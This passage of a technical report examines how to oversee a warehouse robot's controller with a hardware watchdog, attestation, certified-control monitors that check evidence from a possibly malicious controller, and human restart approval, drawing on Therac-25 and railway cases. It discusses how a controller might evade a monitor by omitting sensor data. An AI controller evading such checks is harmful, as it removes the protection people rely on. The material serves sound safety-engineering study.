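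The brakes are harder to check because the direct test is to push against them with the motors, which is impossible while actuator power is off. The watchdog can instead check how long the robot took to make its last stop. If it took 1.5 seconds to stop from top speed when it should have taken one, its brakes may be weak, or it may have been carrying a 200 kg load, which would also add half a second. Without a weight sensor, the watchdog must either withhold power from some loaded robots with healthy brakes or release it to some robots with worn ones.

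Smarter checks on the controller's messages cannot replace this hardware for every command. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) shows why, using language models that allow or deny typed commands to industrial controllers. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is acceptable when a light curtain, a protective row of light beams, is clear, but dangerous when something interrupts the beams. The test therefore pairs the same command with two machine states that require opposite answers, and a model scores only if it gets both right.

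A model that receives only the command gets the same input whether the machine's state is safe or unsafe. If it allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe state and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one. The expected number of correct answers is *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 out of two, however good the model is. Guessing gets both answers right in at most a quarter of pairs on average.

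The 15 pairs were built from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair used one command, and in 12 pairs only one state value differed. The table shows how many pairs each of four models got right.

| Input | Mistral 7B | Mistral Small 24B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Command and rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Command, rules and state | 4 | 13 | 0 | 11 |

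Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model can distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones. On a larger set of 50 cases, of which 33 were unsafe, Mistral Small denied every command when it had only the text and was right 66% of the time. Mistral 7B allowed every command and was right 34% of the time. Neither model could make the distinction, and their ranking would have reversed if 33 of the cases had been safe instead.

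Taukoor and colleagues also tried two ready-made filters for harmful text on 28 commands whose safety depended on the machine's state. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of them. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. The researchers do not call these results error rates, because the filters never received the machine state they would have needed.

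A plain program that applied the rules to the state values got all 50 cases and all 15 pairs right. The same rules had defined the correct answers, so this result is weaker support for a small rule-based watchdog than it appears. As the researchers point out, the perfect score shows that the rules and the state contained enough information, but it is not independent evidence of safety. If a rule had been missing, both the program and the answer key would have lacked it, and the test would not have revealed the gap. The researchers also wrote most of the rules themselves, supplied only clean and current state values, and never ran a command on a machine.

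The argument about identical inputs still applies to any checker. The heartbeat and the eight-bit reply are the same whether the aisle is empty or full of people, so no checker can use them to tell the two cases apart.

### From check to release

Even if the result of a check expires after 30 seconds, the state can change within that time. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 45 m in 30 seconds, so an area that was clear during the check may no longer be clear when the result expires. Taukoor and colleagues list this among the problems that a real installation would have to solve. In computer security, this problem is called "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU), and *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) is about one form of it.

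A shorter validity period helps, but it must leave the supervisor time to look at the robot and press the button. It is better to monitor each condition according to how fast it can change. The watchdog can monitor the scanner, the wheel sensor and the switches continuously from the check onwards, and return to "tripped" if any of them changes. It then reads them all again just before it energises the contactor. If the contacts close 50 ms after that reading, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves 7.5 cm in between.

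Continuous monitoring also catches a change that reverses itself. Someone might step in front of the robot, put a tool on its deck and step away. Checks made only at the start and end would miss the person, because the area would be clear both times.

Releasing power can itself change the machine's state. The brakes can open once power is back on, and a robot on a slope may roll before its motors take the load. The tight speed limit just after release helps, and the watchdog should also trip if the wheels turn without a command.

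### Which software is running?

The robot may pass every physical check and then drive off under the wrong software, for example after a failed update or an attack. Remote attestation is a way for a device to prove to another computer which software it started. Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, use a version that needs little special hardware:

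1. When the device starts, a small boot program reads a secret from the chip and calculates a hash of the main software. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes.
2. The boot program derives a signing key from the secret and the hash, so altered software gets a different key. It also issues a certificate that links the key to the hash.
3. It blocks all access to the secret until the next reset and starts the main software.
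4. A server sends a random number, the software signs it, and the server checks the signature and the certificate.

The hash check detects an outdated or altered program, but not a bug in the approved one. It also does not show whether an attacker has taken over the program in memory since it started. For a learned controller, the hash can identify the file of trained parameters, but it does not show how they will behave in an unfamiliar aisle.

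Attestation only identifies the software. CIDER, a system by Xu and colleagues, is designed to let a server replace that software even when an attacker controls the device and resists. It uses an authenticated watchdog timer. An ordinary watchdog timer accepts a pulse from the local software, which an attacker could also send. The authenticated timer restarts its countdown only when it receives a message protected by the server's cryptographic key. Röckl calls such messages "deferral tickets" in conference slides. Without a valid ticket, the device eventually resets, checks its software and downloads an approved version if necessary. A good ticket would include a fresh random number from the device so that an attacker could not reuse an old ticket.

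After that reset, the device resumes operation by itself. This suits the kind of device CIDER is for, such as an air-quality sensor on a distant roof. On the warehouse robot, an expired ticket should cause a trip that lasts until a person approves release.

The timer also makes the robot depend on its network. If tickets last an hour, an outage longer than that stops the entire fleet. Xu and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot block communication indefinitely, and they cite the security company Symantec, which found that under one percent of one class of flooding attacks in late 2015 lasted more than a day. However, even an outage of a few hours would be expensive for a warehouse.

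CIDER's code on the device is also large, at about 23,000 lines, including a storage driver and a small networking stack. A follow-up design, described in *The Lazarus Effect* (2020), moved the authenticated timer into ARM TrustZone, a protected area of the device's own processor (Al Atiiq and Gehrmann, 2024, *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*). This removes the need for a separate component, but a watchdog built this way would share a chip with the controller it has to stop.

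Measuring a machine's software can also disturb a program that has to meet deadlines. *SMARM+* (2026) covers attestation in real-time settings, and *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) covers a related conflict between uninterruptible security code and an operating system that has to keep time. The warehouse robot can avoid much of this disturbance by attesting its software before release, while it is standing still and a delay of a few seconds is harmless.

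Controllers may be updated often, and if the watchdog stored the hash of every approved version, technicians would have to update the watchdog each time too. It could instead store the manufacturer's public key and accept a signed statement that a version is approved. New versions would then require no change to the watchdog, but it would need code to verify signatures.

### Evidence from the controller

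None of these challenges would resolve the narrow-gap case, where the watchdog stops the robot unnecessarily and an engineer is tempted to let the controller overrule it. Certified control, an architecture from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, offers a solution in which the controller must submit evidence that its next action is safe and a small monitor checks that evidence.

*"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Richmond, 2020) explains that a monitor should prevent accidents, avoid unnecessary interventions, and be simple enough to verify. An ordinary monitor can hardly meet all three goals, because telling snowflakes from obstacles takes complicated software. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so in certified control the complicated software selects the evidence and the monitor only checks it.

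Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, worked this out for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Each lidar point shows that the beam travelled unobstructed up to that point. The controller discards the points that it takes for snow and submits the rest in a certificate, together with the proposed action. The monitor then checks three things:

- Every point lies at least the stopping distance away.
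- The points span the whole cross-section of the lane.
- No gap between neighbouring points exceeds a set limit.

Suppose the path is 80 cm wide, the points reach both edges, and the gaps are at most 10 cm. A box 12 cm wide cannot fit between two points, so at least one beam would have hit it and returned a shorter distance. In the full design, the lidar signs its measurements, so the controller cannot alter them. The controller can only leave points out, and omitting those on an obstacle creates a gap that the monitor detects. The same argument applies vertically, with larger gaps.

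The researchers tested the monitor on a one-tenth scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when the lane behind the confetti was free. When they changed the controller so that it wrongly discarded points on thin plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate.

The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, almost 70 times as many. However, 2,064 of the controller's lines came from two general-purpose libraries, and the researchers wrote only 98 lines themselves, to generate certificates. The ratio is therefore a rough guide, though a production controller would be far larger. More importantly, the monitor was short enough for Jackson and colleagues to prove by hand that its code matches its specification. They also used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument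 for up to about 100 points.

In an earlier paper, also titled *Certified Control*, Chow, Richmond and colleagues applied the method to lane markings. The controller submits a camera image and the lane lines it has found. The monitor checks that the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart, and match bright lines or edges in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected some certificates because traffic hid the markings or the paint had faded. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which the warehouse robot would travel 27 cm.

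A stripe of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, so the researchers added lidar points to show that the lines lie on the ground. When they imitated the barrier by raising one strip of tape on a platform, the monitor rejected the certificate. But the monitor had no way to check the controller's calculation of where the ground was.

The lidar certificate covers only size and shape, so a paper bag counts the same as a rock, and a tall, thin pole can stand undetected between two points. The permitted gap also widens with distance. Chow and colleagues give a setting that rules out obstacles 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, but only those 90 cm wide at 96 m, where a motorcycle could go undetected. The method therefore works well for short stopping distances. At the warehouse robot's 1.35 m, the same setting would rule out any tall enough obstacle wider than about 1.3 cm.

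The experiments did not include a malicious controller, because the model car's lidar did not sign its data. Jackson and colleagues measured signing separately. A shared-secret scheme took 1.4 ms to sign and verify 100 points, during which the warehouse robot travels 2 mm. One common public-key scheme took about half a second, during which the robot travels 76 cm. The signed points would also need a time stamp, or the controller could submit old points recorded when the aisle was empty.

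Their most basic assumption is that someone can justify the controller's decisions with a logical argument. A network that turns camera images directly into motor commands produces no such argument. A separate conventional program could still select lidar points for the certificate. If it selected them badly, the robot would stop more often but would not become less safe.

### How the checks enlarge the watchdog

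The realistic candidates for the warehouse robot are a windowed heartbeat, a question-and-answer exchange, and the physical checks. Even without them, the release logic has five yes-or-no inputs: the emergency stop, the reset button, the approval button, the feedback contact, and the controller's signal that it is commanding no movement. These allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and each further input doubles the number.

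| Addition | New parts in the watchdog | Inputs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release logic alone | None | 5 | 32 |
| Windowed heartbeat | A timer with an earliest and a latest time | 6 | 64 |
| Question and answer | An eight-bit register, the reply rule and a two-way link | 7 | 128 |
| Physical checks | Connections for a wheel sensor, two brake switches, an arm switch and a scanner | 12 | 4,096 |

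A test rig that tried one combination per second would need about two minutes for 128 combinations and a little over an hour for 4,096. Repeating all 4,096 in each of the four states of the release logic would take four and a half hours. That is still feasible, but it doesn't test the order and timing of events, where many mistakes occur.

The count also understates the scanner's complexity. The release logic receives a single input from it, "area clear", but the scanner needs a rotating mirror, a processor and software that distinguishes people from shelves to produce that input. Someone has to show that this software works, and buying a certified scanner shifts that task to the manufacturer.

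Adding checks also causes more false refusals. If each of the five physical inputs wrongly blocks release once in a thousand attempts, a fleet of a hundred robots with one release each per day gets a false refusal about every other day, often enough that staff will soon learn which switch to tap to clear it.

If the designers wanted to drop one of the three challenges, question and answer would be the best choice. It tests a processor, and the watchdog can mostly handle that processor's failures through the heartbeat and its own speed limit. The physical checks are far more burdensome, but only they would reveal a jammed brake.

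## What should human approval involve, and how reliable is it?

The supervisor's approval adds to the watchdog's checks only if she looks at the warehouse robot before pressing the button. Safety standards contain detailed rules for the button but can do little to ensure that she looks.

### Rules for the reset button

IEC 60204-1, which defines the stop categories, also separates reset from start. Under its 2016 edition, quoted in ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, resetting an emergency stop may "only permit restarting".

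ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related machine controls, has more detailed requirements. Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial controls, lists those in the previous edition. The person must act deliberately, using a separate, hand-operated device, and have an unobstructed view of the danger zone while operating it. The reset may work only if all safety functions and protective equipment are in working order, and it must not cause any motion itself. The parts that process the reset must be reliable enough that they don't weaken the safety function they restore.

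Where part of the danger zone is hidden, the older edition suggests a second button. The person presses one button inside the zone, then walks out and presses the one outside within a limited time. This makes her pass through the area she might otherwise have assumed was empty.

These rules were written for machines with a human start command, which gives the operator a second chance to notice a colleague's arm in the machine. On the warehouse robot, approval is the last human action before the robot moves, so the rules about deliberate action and a clear view should apply to the approval button as well as the reset button.

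### Pressing and letting go

A button's signal is on while someone holds the button down, and it stays on if the button is taped down or jammed. The older edition of ISO 13849-1 therefore allows a reset only when the signal changes from on to off (the falling edge), which happens when the person lets go but not while the button is stuck.

Resetting on the falling edge also protects against a short circuit between the button's wire and the supply. The short circuit turns the signal on, as a press would, and leaves it on. A circuit that resets on the rising edge, the change from off to on, would be reset by this even though nobody had touched the button.

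The current edition is less strict. It requires a monitored signal change but accepts either edge, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023). ABB's emergency-stop software uses the rising edge. If the reset signal is already on while the software waits for the emergency-stop button to be released, the software reports an error and keeps its output off until the reset signal goes off. This guards against the taped button, but a short circuit at the right moment could still register as a press.

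The falling edge seems the better choice for the watchdog, since it requires nothing extra. A loose wire that makes and breaks contact could still pass as a button press, because it produces both edges. The watchdog could reject signals shorter than a tenth of a second or longer than three seconds, which would exclude most loose contacts and people leaning on the button.

### When a machine may restart by itself

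Some stops don't need a person to end them. Robot standards distinguish an emergency stop, which someone triggers by hand, from a protective stop, which a safety device such as a laser scanner triggers. According to SICK's *sBot Stop* (2019), a manual for a robot safety system, the pre-2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, requires a person to reset and restart the robot after an emergency stop. After a protective stop, it allows an automatic or manual restart, depending on the type of robot and the risk assessment.

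The difference makes sense because a scanner that stops a robot when someone steps into its field can also detect when the field is empty again. When someone presses an emergency-stop button, no sensor records the reason, so twisting the button back out does not show that the reason has gone.

ISO 13849-1 leaves the details to the specification of each safety function. DGUV says this specification must include the conditions for a restart and any further requirements from standards for particular machines. The warehouse robot would come under ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks. ISO 17757 covers autonomous mining machines, and ISO 18497 covers autonomous farm machines. Setting restart conditions is harder for these machines than for a robot arm in a fenced cell, because their danger zone moves with them and a sensor that covers it in one aisle may not cover it around the next corner.

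The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, applies from 20 January 2027. A later regulation amended it to fit better with the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI in machinery are not yet available, but that the essential health and safety requirements still apply in full.

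HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, describes a new requirement for autonomous mobile machinery as a supervisory function that lets a person receive information about the machine remotely and stop it safely. The supervisor needs little information to stop the warehouse robot, because an unnecessary stop only wastes time. Approving a release remotely requires much more, since the supervisor has to know that nobody is touching the robot. A new clause in the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to limit remote access so that it cannot endanger anyone unnoticed in the danger zone.

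### The Therac-25

The best-known case of people restarting a machine they should have left off involves the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had one. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

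AECL had helped to build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, by adding a computer to machines that could already work without one. Both models kept their hardware safety features. The Therac-20 had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam's scanning, and mechanical interlocks to physically prevent unsafe settings. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware, leaving much of the work to software.

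One programmer had written that software over several years, reusing some routines from the earlier models. Several tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so the outcome could depend on which task ran first. Leveson and Turner found that such timing errors played an important part in the accidents. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹, with no justification.

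The operator sat at a console outside the treatment room. *The Operator Interface*, a supplement about this console, describes two ways the machine could shut down after an error. A "treatment suspend" required a full reset. After a "treatment pause", which was considered less serious, the operator only had to press the P key, for "proceed", and treatment resumed with the same settings. The machine allowed this up to five times before it required a full reset.

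The operator could learn little from the messages. Some consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. The program also gave no warning when the radiation exceeded what the measuring chambers could register. Stops were frequent and usually harmless. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to malfunctions and had learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

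On 26 July 1985, a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, came for her twenty-fourth treatment. The machine shut down after five seconds, and the console showed an error code, "no dose" and "treatment pause". According to an account reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the operator pressed the proceed key, as was standard procedure, and the machine shut down in the same way. She made four such attempts after the first one, and the patient received an overdose.

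AECL blamed a faulty microswitch, modified it and told users that the machine was now safer. In November 1985, the Canadian radiation authorities asked for additional hardware interlocks. Four of the six overdoses came after that request. In December, a patient at Yakima, Washington, developed a striped reddening of the skin. Leveson and Turner write that the clinic did not know the cause and continued to treat her. When the clinic asked AECL about it, the company replied that an overdose was impossible. After an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, engineers looked for an electrical fault and found none, and the hospital put the machine back into service. Four days later it overdosed another patient, and this time the investigation found a software problem. A recall in 1987 finally added hardware safeguards against software errors.

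Leveson and Turner warn against assigning an accident to a single cause, and the proceed key was not the only one here. The software errors had other causes, but the key removed the delay in which somebody might have asked why the machine kept stopping. The operator also could not answer that question from her chair, because the display was wrong and the patient was in another room.

The Therac-20's software had problems related to those in the Therac-25, but nobody had recognised them because the hardware interlocks prevented injuries. The two machines differed in other ways, so this is not a clean test, but it supports keeping the means of removing power separate from the controller. It also suggests that the interlocks protected patients better than the operators' approvals did.

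### Train drivers who reset and continued

Unlike the Therac-25 operators, who followed their instructions, British train drivers sometimes broke theirs when they restarted after an automatic stop. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver must then speak to the signaller before moving. The signaller has a panel that shows where the trains are, so the rule involves someone with different information from the driver's.

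On 18 August 2006, a freight train driver at Purley, south of London, could not see his own signal from where he had stopped. He mistook the neighbouring platform's green signal for his own and drove off. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) stopped the train 35 m past the red signal. According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal T172 passed at danger at Purley station, Surrey* (2007), the driver cleared the stop by switching the cab controls off and on again with a key, then set off without calling anyone. He was moving again 52 seconds after passing the red signal.

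A passenger train had started from the next platform on a conflicting route. Its driver saw the freight train and braked from 19 km/h. The freight train forced its way through a set of points and continued until the signaller noticed on his panel that it was still moving and turned another signal red. By then it was about 1.5 km past the first signal. Nobody was hurt.

The driver had 36 years' experience and had never passed a red signal before. But TPWS had stopped him twice at Purley for no reason that RAIB could find, and he assumed this stop was another false one. He could also see green signals ahead. He had slept badly, and RAIB lists fatigue as a possible factor.

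He had pressed an override button as he left the yard to try to prevent a false stop. The override lasts 60 seconds and had run out about a minute before he reached the red signal. If it had still been active, TPWS would not have braked the train. Any temporary bypass of a watchdog should therefore expire automatically after a short time.

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) counted 22 cases since July 2001 in which drivers had reset the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) and continued without permission. This happened in four of the last fifty TPWS interventions at signals (8%). With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The figure is still a rare measurement of how often trained people wrongly restart a machine after a safety device has stopped it.

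The Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB) looked into the reasons. TPWS often braked trains near speed restrictions and at the ends of terminal platforms, where it worked as designed but drivers considered the braking unnecessary. Drivers had to report each stop both to the signaller and in writing, but RSSB estimated that they reported only about a third of them. On many trains, the same flashing light indicated a stop by either TPWS or an older warning system, and it was often outside the driver's main field of view. In another case, at Newport, the driver never realised that TPWS had stopped him.

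The approved reset released the brakes after about a minute. Drivers were using the key method instead because it took only about 30 seconds.

RAIB recommended that the cab display identify a stop caused by a red signal and that the key no longer clear it. The industry changed the reporting rules and began to adjust the speed setting at terminal platforms. Network Rail, which owns the track, also applied to the railway inspectorate to remove about 40% of the TPWS equipment at speed restrictions. RSSB later developed clearer cab panels in *Justification of TPWS modifications identified in reset and continue research (T725)*. Most of these measures are meant to reduce pointless stops and give drivers better information, and none of them depends on drivers becoming more careful.

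Despite these cases, TPWS was the main reason the risk from trains passing red signals fell by 92% in the six years to March 2007. RSSB estimated the benefit lost through reset-and-continue at 13% of the remaining risk, or about 1% of the original risk. An automatic stop can be very valuable even if people sometimes end it when they shouldn't. Many trains that TPWS stops are no longer in danger once they are stationary, and the same is probably true of robots.

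### Defeated safeguards

A supervisor who finds the approval too slow may approve carelessly, or she or someone above her may have the watchdog bypassed with a piece of wire. German accident insurers have studied how often people defeat safeguards on ordinary machines. For *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed about a thousand safety experts and examined about 200 machines. According to DGUV, the experts estimated that people defeated safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, either permanently or from time to time.

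A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, collected 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. The apparent improvement since 2006 is uncertain because the newer publication describes the 2006 result as applying to safeguards on metalworking machines. In the sector that covers wood and metal, the new figure is 39.6%, which would mean no improvement. Both the 2006 and newer figures are estimates by safety specialists, and DGUV recruited many of its respondents at trade fairs and on social media.

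When asked which tasks most often lead people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance. These are the tasks that follow a trip. People need to watch the machine move to find out what is wrong, and if the manufacturer has provided no safe way to do that, they defeat the safeguards to do it.

Just over half of the respondents knew of a case where a superior knew about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33%, against 22.9% elsewhere. This difference doesn't prove that tolerance causes tampering, since managers are more likely to know about tampering where it is common. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from manipulated safeguards.

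The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function. The time people lose to false trips of the watchdog is therefore a safety problem, because it gives them a reason to bypass it.

### How many approvals for each real fault?

Suppose the operator has 100 warehouse robots that each run 5,000 hours a year. Each robot has one real fault a year that would make release dangerous, so the fleet has 100 such faults a year. If each robot also trips falsely once every 100 hours, the fleet has 500,000 ÷ 100 = 5,000 false trips a year. The staff must deal with 5,100 trips a year, or 51 for each real fault.

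The odds are 50 to 1 that any given trip is false, so the chance that fifty trips in a row are all false is (50/51)⁵⁰, or about 37%. A supervisor who has just cleared fifty false trips would be right to think that the next one is probably false too.

Suppose the state check blocks release in 90 of the 100 real faults. The supervisor then sees only the remaining ten, among the same 5,000 false trips.

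| One false trip per robot every | False trips a year in the fleet | Approvals per real fault, without state check | Approvals per real fault, with state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50,000 | 501 | 5,001 |
| 100 hours | 5,000 | 51 | 501 |
| 1,000 hours | 500 | 6 | 51 |

A good state check thus leaves the supervisor with a tenth as many faults to catch, which makes the job more monotonous. The ten faults that remain are also the ones the sensors cannot detect, so the display will not show them.

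The check is still worth having. If the supervisor wrongly approved 8% of real faults, the rate at which train drivers reset TPWS and continued, there would be eight dangerous releases a year without the check. With it, there would be fewer than one if she stayed equally attentive, and five if boredom made her miss half of the ten faults that still reached her. The check would increase dangerous releases only if she missed more than eight of the ten. However, the 8% comes from train drivers, and a supervisor at a desk could do much worse.

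Approval fatigue and automation bias are different weaknesses. Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without checking them, which develops after many needless requests. Fewer false trips should reduce it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own observation, or to stop observing. It may grow as the machine improves, because people find it hard to doubt a check that has always been right. The Therac-25 operator had reasons for both, since she had seen dozens of harmless stops and her display showed "no dose". Neither her case nor the one at Purley was an experiment that varied the number of false alarms, so they cannot show how much each weakness contributed or what rate of false trips makes a supervisor stop looking.

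### What the approval should require

Approving at the robot is the most obvious requirement and takes the most time. If the supervisor needs five minutes to walk there, look at it and walk back, 5,100 watchdog trips take 425 hours a year, more than four hours for each real fault. Approving from her desk in ten seconds would take 14 hours, so the temptation to move the button there will be strong. Reducing false trips to one every 1,000 hours would cut the 425 hours to 50 and do more for honest approvals than any instruction.

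A camera may replace the walk if it shows the whole danger zone, including the space under the chassis, where a hand might be. Ordinary aisle cameras do not show that space. The camera's connection to the screen must not run through the controller.

ISO 13849-1 requires the button to be outside the danger zone, but a person pressing a button on the robot is inside it. The button could go on the side, away from the direction of travel, and the watchdog could sound a warning and wait five seconds after the approval before it restores power. The supervisor can walk 7.5 m in that time. Where shelves hide one side of the robot, designers could adapt the two-button procedure by putting a button on each side and requiring the supervisor to press them one after the other within 20 seconds. She would then have to walk around the robot, but she might still not look down.

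The supervisor should also learn why the watchdog tripped. One lamp for each cause would be enough, for example "signal late", "too fast", "emergency stop" and "watchdog fault". The lamps should be wired to the watchdog, and their labels should be clear to someone who has never read the manual. The lamps add outputs that engineers must test, and they show only the condition the watchdog detected. "Signal late" could mean a crashed controller or a loose plug, so a supervisor who treats the label as a diagnosis may stop looking too early.

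Extra questions on a screen are less promising. The Therac-25 originally required operators to type in the treatment data a second time so that the computer could compare them with the settings on the machine. After operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the data by pressing the return key. Operators could then press the key several times in quick succession without checking the data, and this change contributed to several accidents. Supervisors would probably come to confirm a box that asks "Is the area clear?" without checking either. It might help to ask the supervisor what she sees before the display shows that the state check has passed, since she cannot then simply agree with it. But this adds perhaps half a minute to every approval, which is as much time as the drivers saved by using their key.

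If a robot trips again within ten minutes of its release, releasing it a second time should require a second person. The five attempts that the Therac-25 allowed were far too many. If false trips occur at random, once every 100 hours, the chance of one within ten minutes of a release is 1 in 600, so a second trip that soon suggests that the cause of the first is still there. At that rate, the rule would produce only eight or nine needless calls a year in the whole fleet. In practice, false trips tend to cluster, for example when a sensor is dirty, so there would be more calls, but a dirty sensor needs attention anyway.

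The second person should have different information or a different interest, like the signaller at Purley. A good choice would be a technician who can read the fault record and is not responsible for the queue of waiting robots. If two people each miss 8% of faults independently, both will miss the same fault in 0.64% of cases. If the second only countersigns the first person's decision, the figure stays at 8%. The watchdog has to enforce the rule with a second key, because the rail rule depended on drivers making the call and some did not make it. On a night shift with one employee, the robot would have to wait until morning.

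When the state check fails, nobody should be able to approve a return to normal operation. Otherwise the supervisor will learn that they can override the check. The drawback is that a broken switch can fail the check when the robot is fine. The robot then blocks the aisle, and someone will try to bypass the switch with a piece of wire.

To avoid that, the designers could add a recovery mode that lets a person move the robot at 0.1 m/s while holding down a button. At that speed, the robot has 2 joules of kinetic energy instead of 450, and its brakes stop it within a few millimetres once they close. The mode also gives technicians a safe way to watch the robot move, which addresses the most common reason for defeating safeguards. It doesn't help when a brake is jammed, in which case the robot needs wheel chocks and a tow. It also adds a fifth state and a second speed limit to the watchdog,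 and engineers have to test both.

### When a person adds only delay

All these measures assume that the supervisor can find out something the watchdog has not already measured. If she sits in a control room and sees only the message "trip cleared, checks passed", she will see it whether or not someone is lying under the robot. Like the language models that received only a command, she cannot tell the two cases apart, however careful she is. Her approval then adds a delay and someone to hold responsible for an accident, but it does not make the robot safer.

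Automatic restart is the better design in such cases, provided that the sensors cover the danger. For example, a robot that stops for a pedestrian crossing the aisle can continue when its path is clear. Asking for approval each time would produce hundreds of needless requests a day and train everyone to ignore them. The controller can handle these stops with the power on, and the watchdog needs to trip only if the controller fails to stop the robot.

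The contactor test at the start of each shift also cuts power. If every robot needed approval after it, even one shift a day would mean 36,500 approvals a year, seven times as many as for all the trips together. Yet nothing has gone wrong during such a test, since the watchdog opens the contactor itself while the robot stands in its charging bay, and the test takes less than a second. The watchdog could reasonably restore power on its own, as long as the scanner detects nobody nearby throughout the test and the feedback contact responds correctly. Because this lets power return without a person's approval, the designers should allow it only for this test, with the robot at a standstill, and only once per shift.

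Automatic restart can be the safer choice where reaching the machine is dangerous. If a driverless truck stops in a part of a mine that is closed to people, sending someone to inspect it may be more dangerous than letting it restart. But the area has to be reliably closed, with gates that register whether anyone has entered.

The return of a late heartbeat does not justify an automatic restart, because the heartbeat does not show whether someone has walked up to the stalled robot.

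## How do redundant safety architectures do the same job?

A watchdog with one contactor cannot stop the robot if that contactor welds shut. A redundant architecture guards against this with at least one more channel, which is a complete path from the sensor that detects a danger to the switch that removes actuator power.

A channel can fail dangerously, or it can trip needlessly, which engineers call a safe failure. Designers can combine channels to protect against either kind of failure, but with only two channels, protecting against one makes the other more likely.

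### Four arrangements

Engineers describe the combinations as "M out of N", where N is the number of channels and M is how many must work for the machine to trip. A single watchdog is one-out-of-one. The warehouse robot could have three others:

- **One-out-of-two.** Two watchdogs each control a contactor, and the motor current flows through one contactor after the other. Either watchdog can stop the robot alone.
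- **Two-out-of-two.** The contactors sit side by side, so current flows while either is closed. Both watchdogs must trip to stop the robot.
- **Two-out-of-three.** Any two of three watchdogs can stop the robot.

Two-out-of-three voting can be done by wiring contacts together, without a computer. Each of the three watchdogs operates two contacts, and the designers wire these into three parallel branches. Each branch has two contacts in series, from A and B, B and C, or C and A. If only A trips, current still flows through the branch with B and C. If A and B both trip, every branch has an open contact and the current stops.

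| Arrangement | If one channel fails dangerously | If one channel trips needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | Nothing can stop the robot | The robot stops |
| One-out-of-two | The other channel can still stop it | The robot stops |
| Two-out-of-two | Nothing can stop the robot | The robot keeps running |
| Two-out-of-three | The other two can still stop it | The robot keeps running |

The right-hand column affects how many approvals people must give for each real fault. The fleet of 100 robots in the earlier example had 5,000 false trips a year, which meant 51 approvals for each real fault. Adding a second watchdog with as many false trips, in a one-out-of-two arrangement, would raise these figures to 10,000 false trips and 101 approvals. The increase would be smaller if both watchdogs often tripped for the same reason, such as a late heartbeat from the controller.

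### Redundancy that stops and redundancy that continues

*Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), a survey of safety designs, distinguishes fail-silent systems, which reach a safe state by excluding the failed parts, from fail-operational systems, which reach a safe state while maintaining their original function.

Two channels that check each other are usually enough for a fail-silent system. On the Airbus A310, two different programs on separate microprocessors control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew can continue the flight and land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and any disagreement between them turned the signals red.

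A disagreement between two channels does not show which one is wrong, so the system can only stop. To continue, it needs a third channel to outvote the faulty one, or a second pair that takes over when the first shuts down. An aircraft's flight controls may need to keep operating after a fault, but a warehouse robot on a level floor doesn't. The case for two-out-of-three voting on the robot is that it prevents false trips.

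### What a second channel is worth

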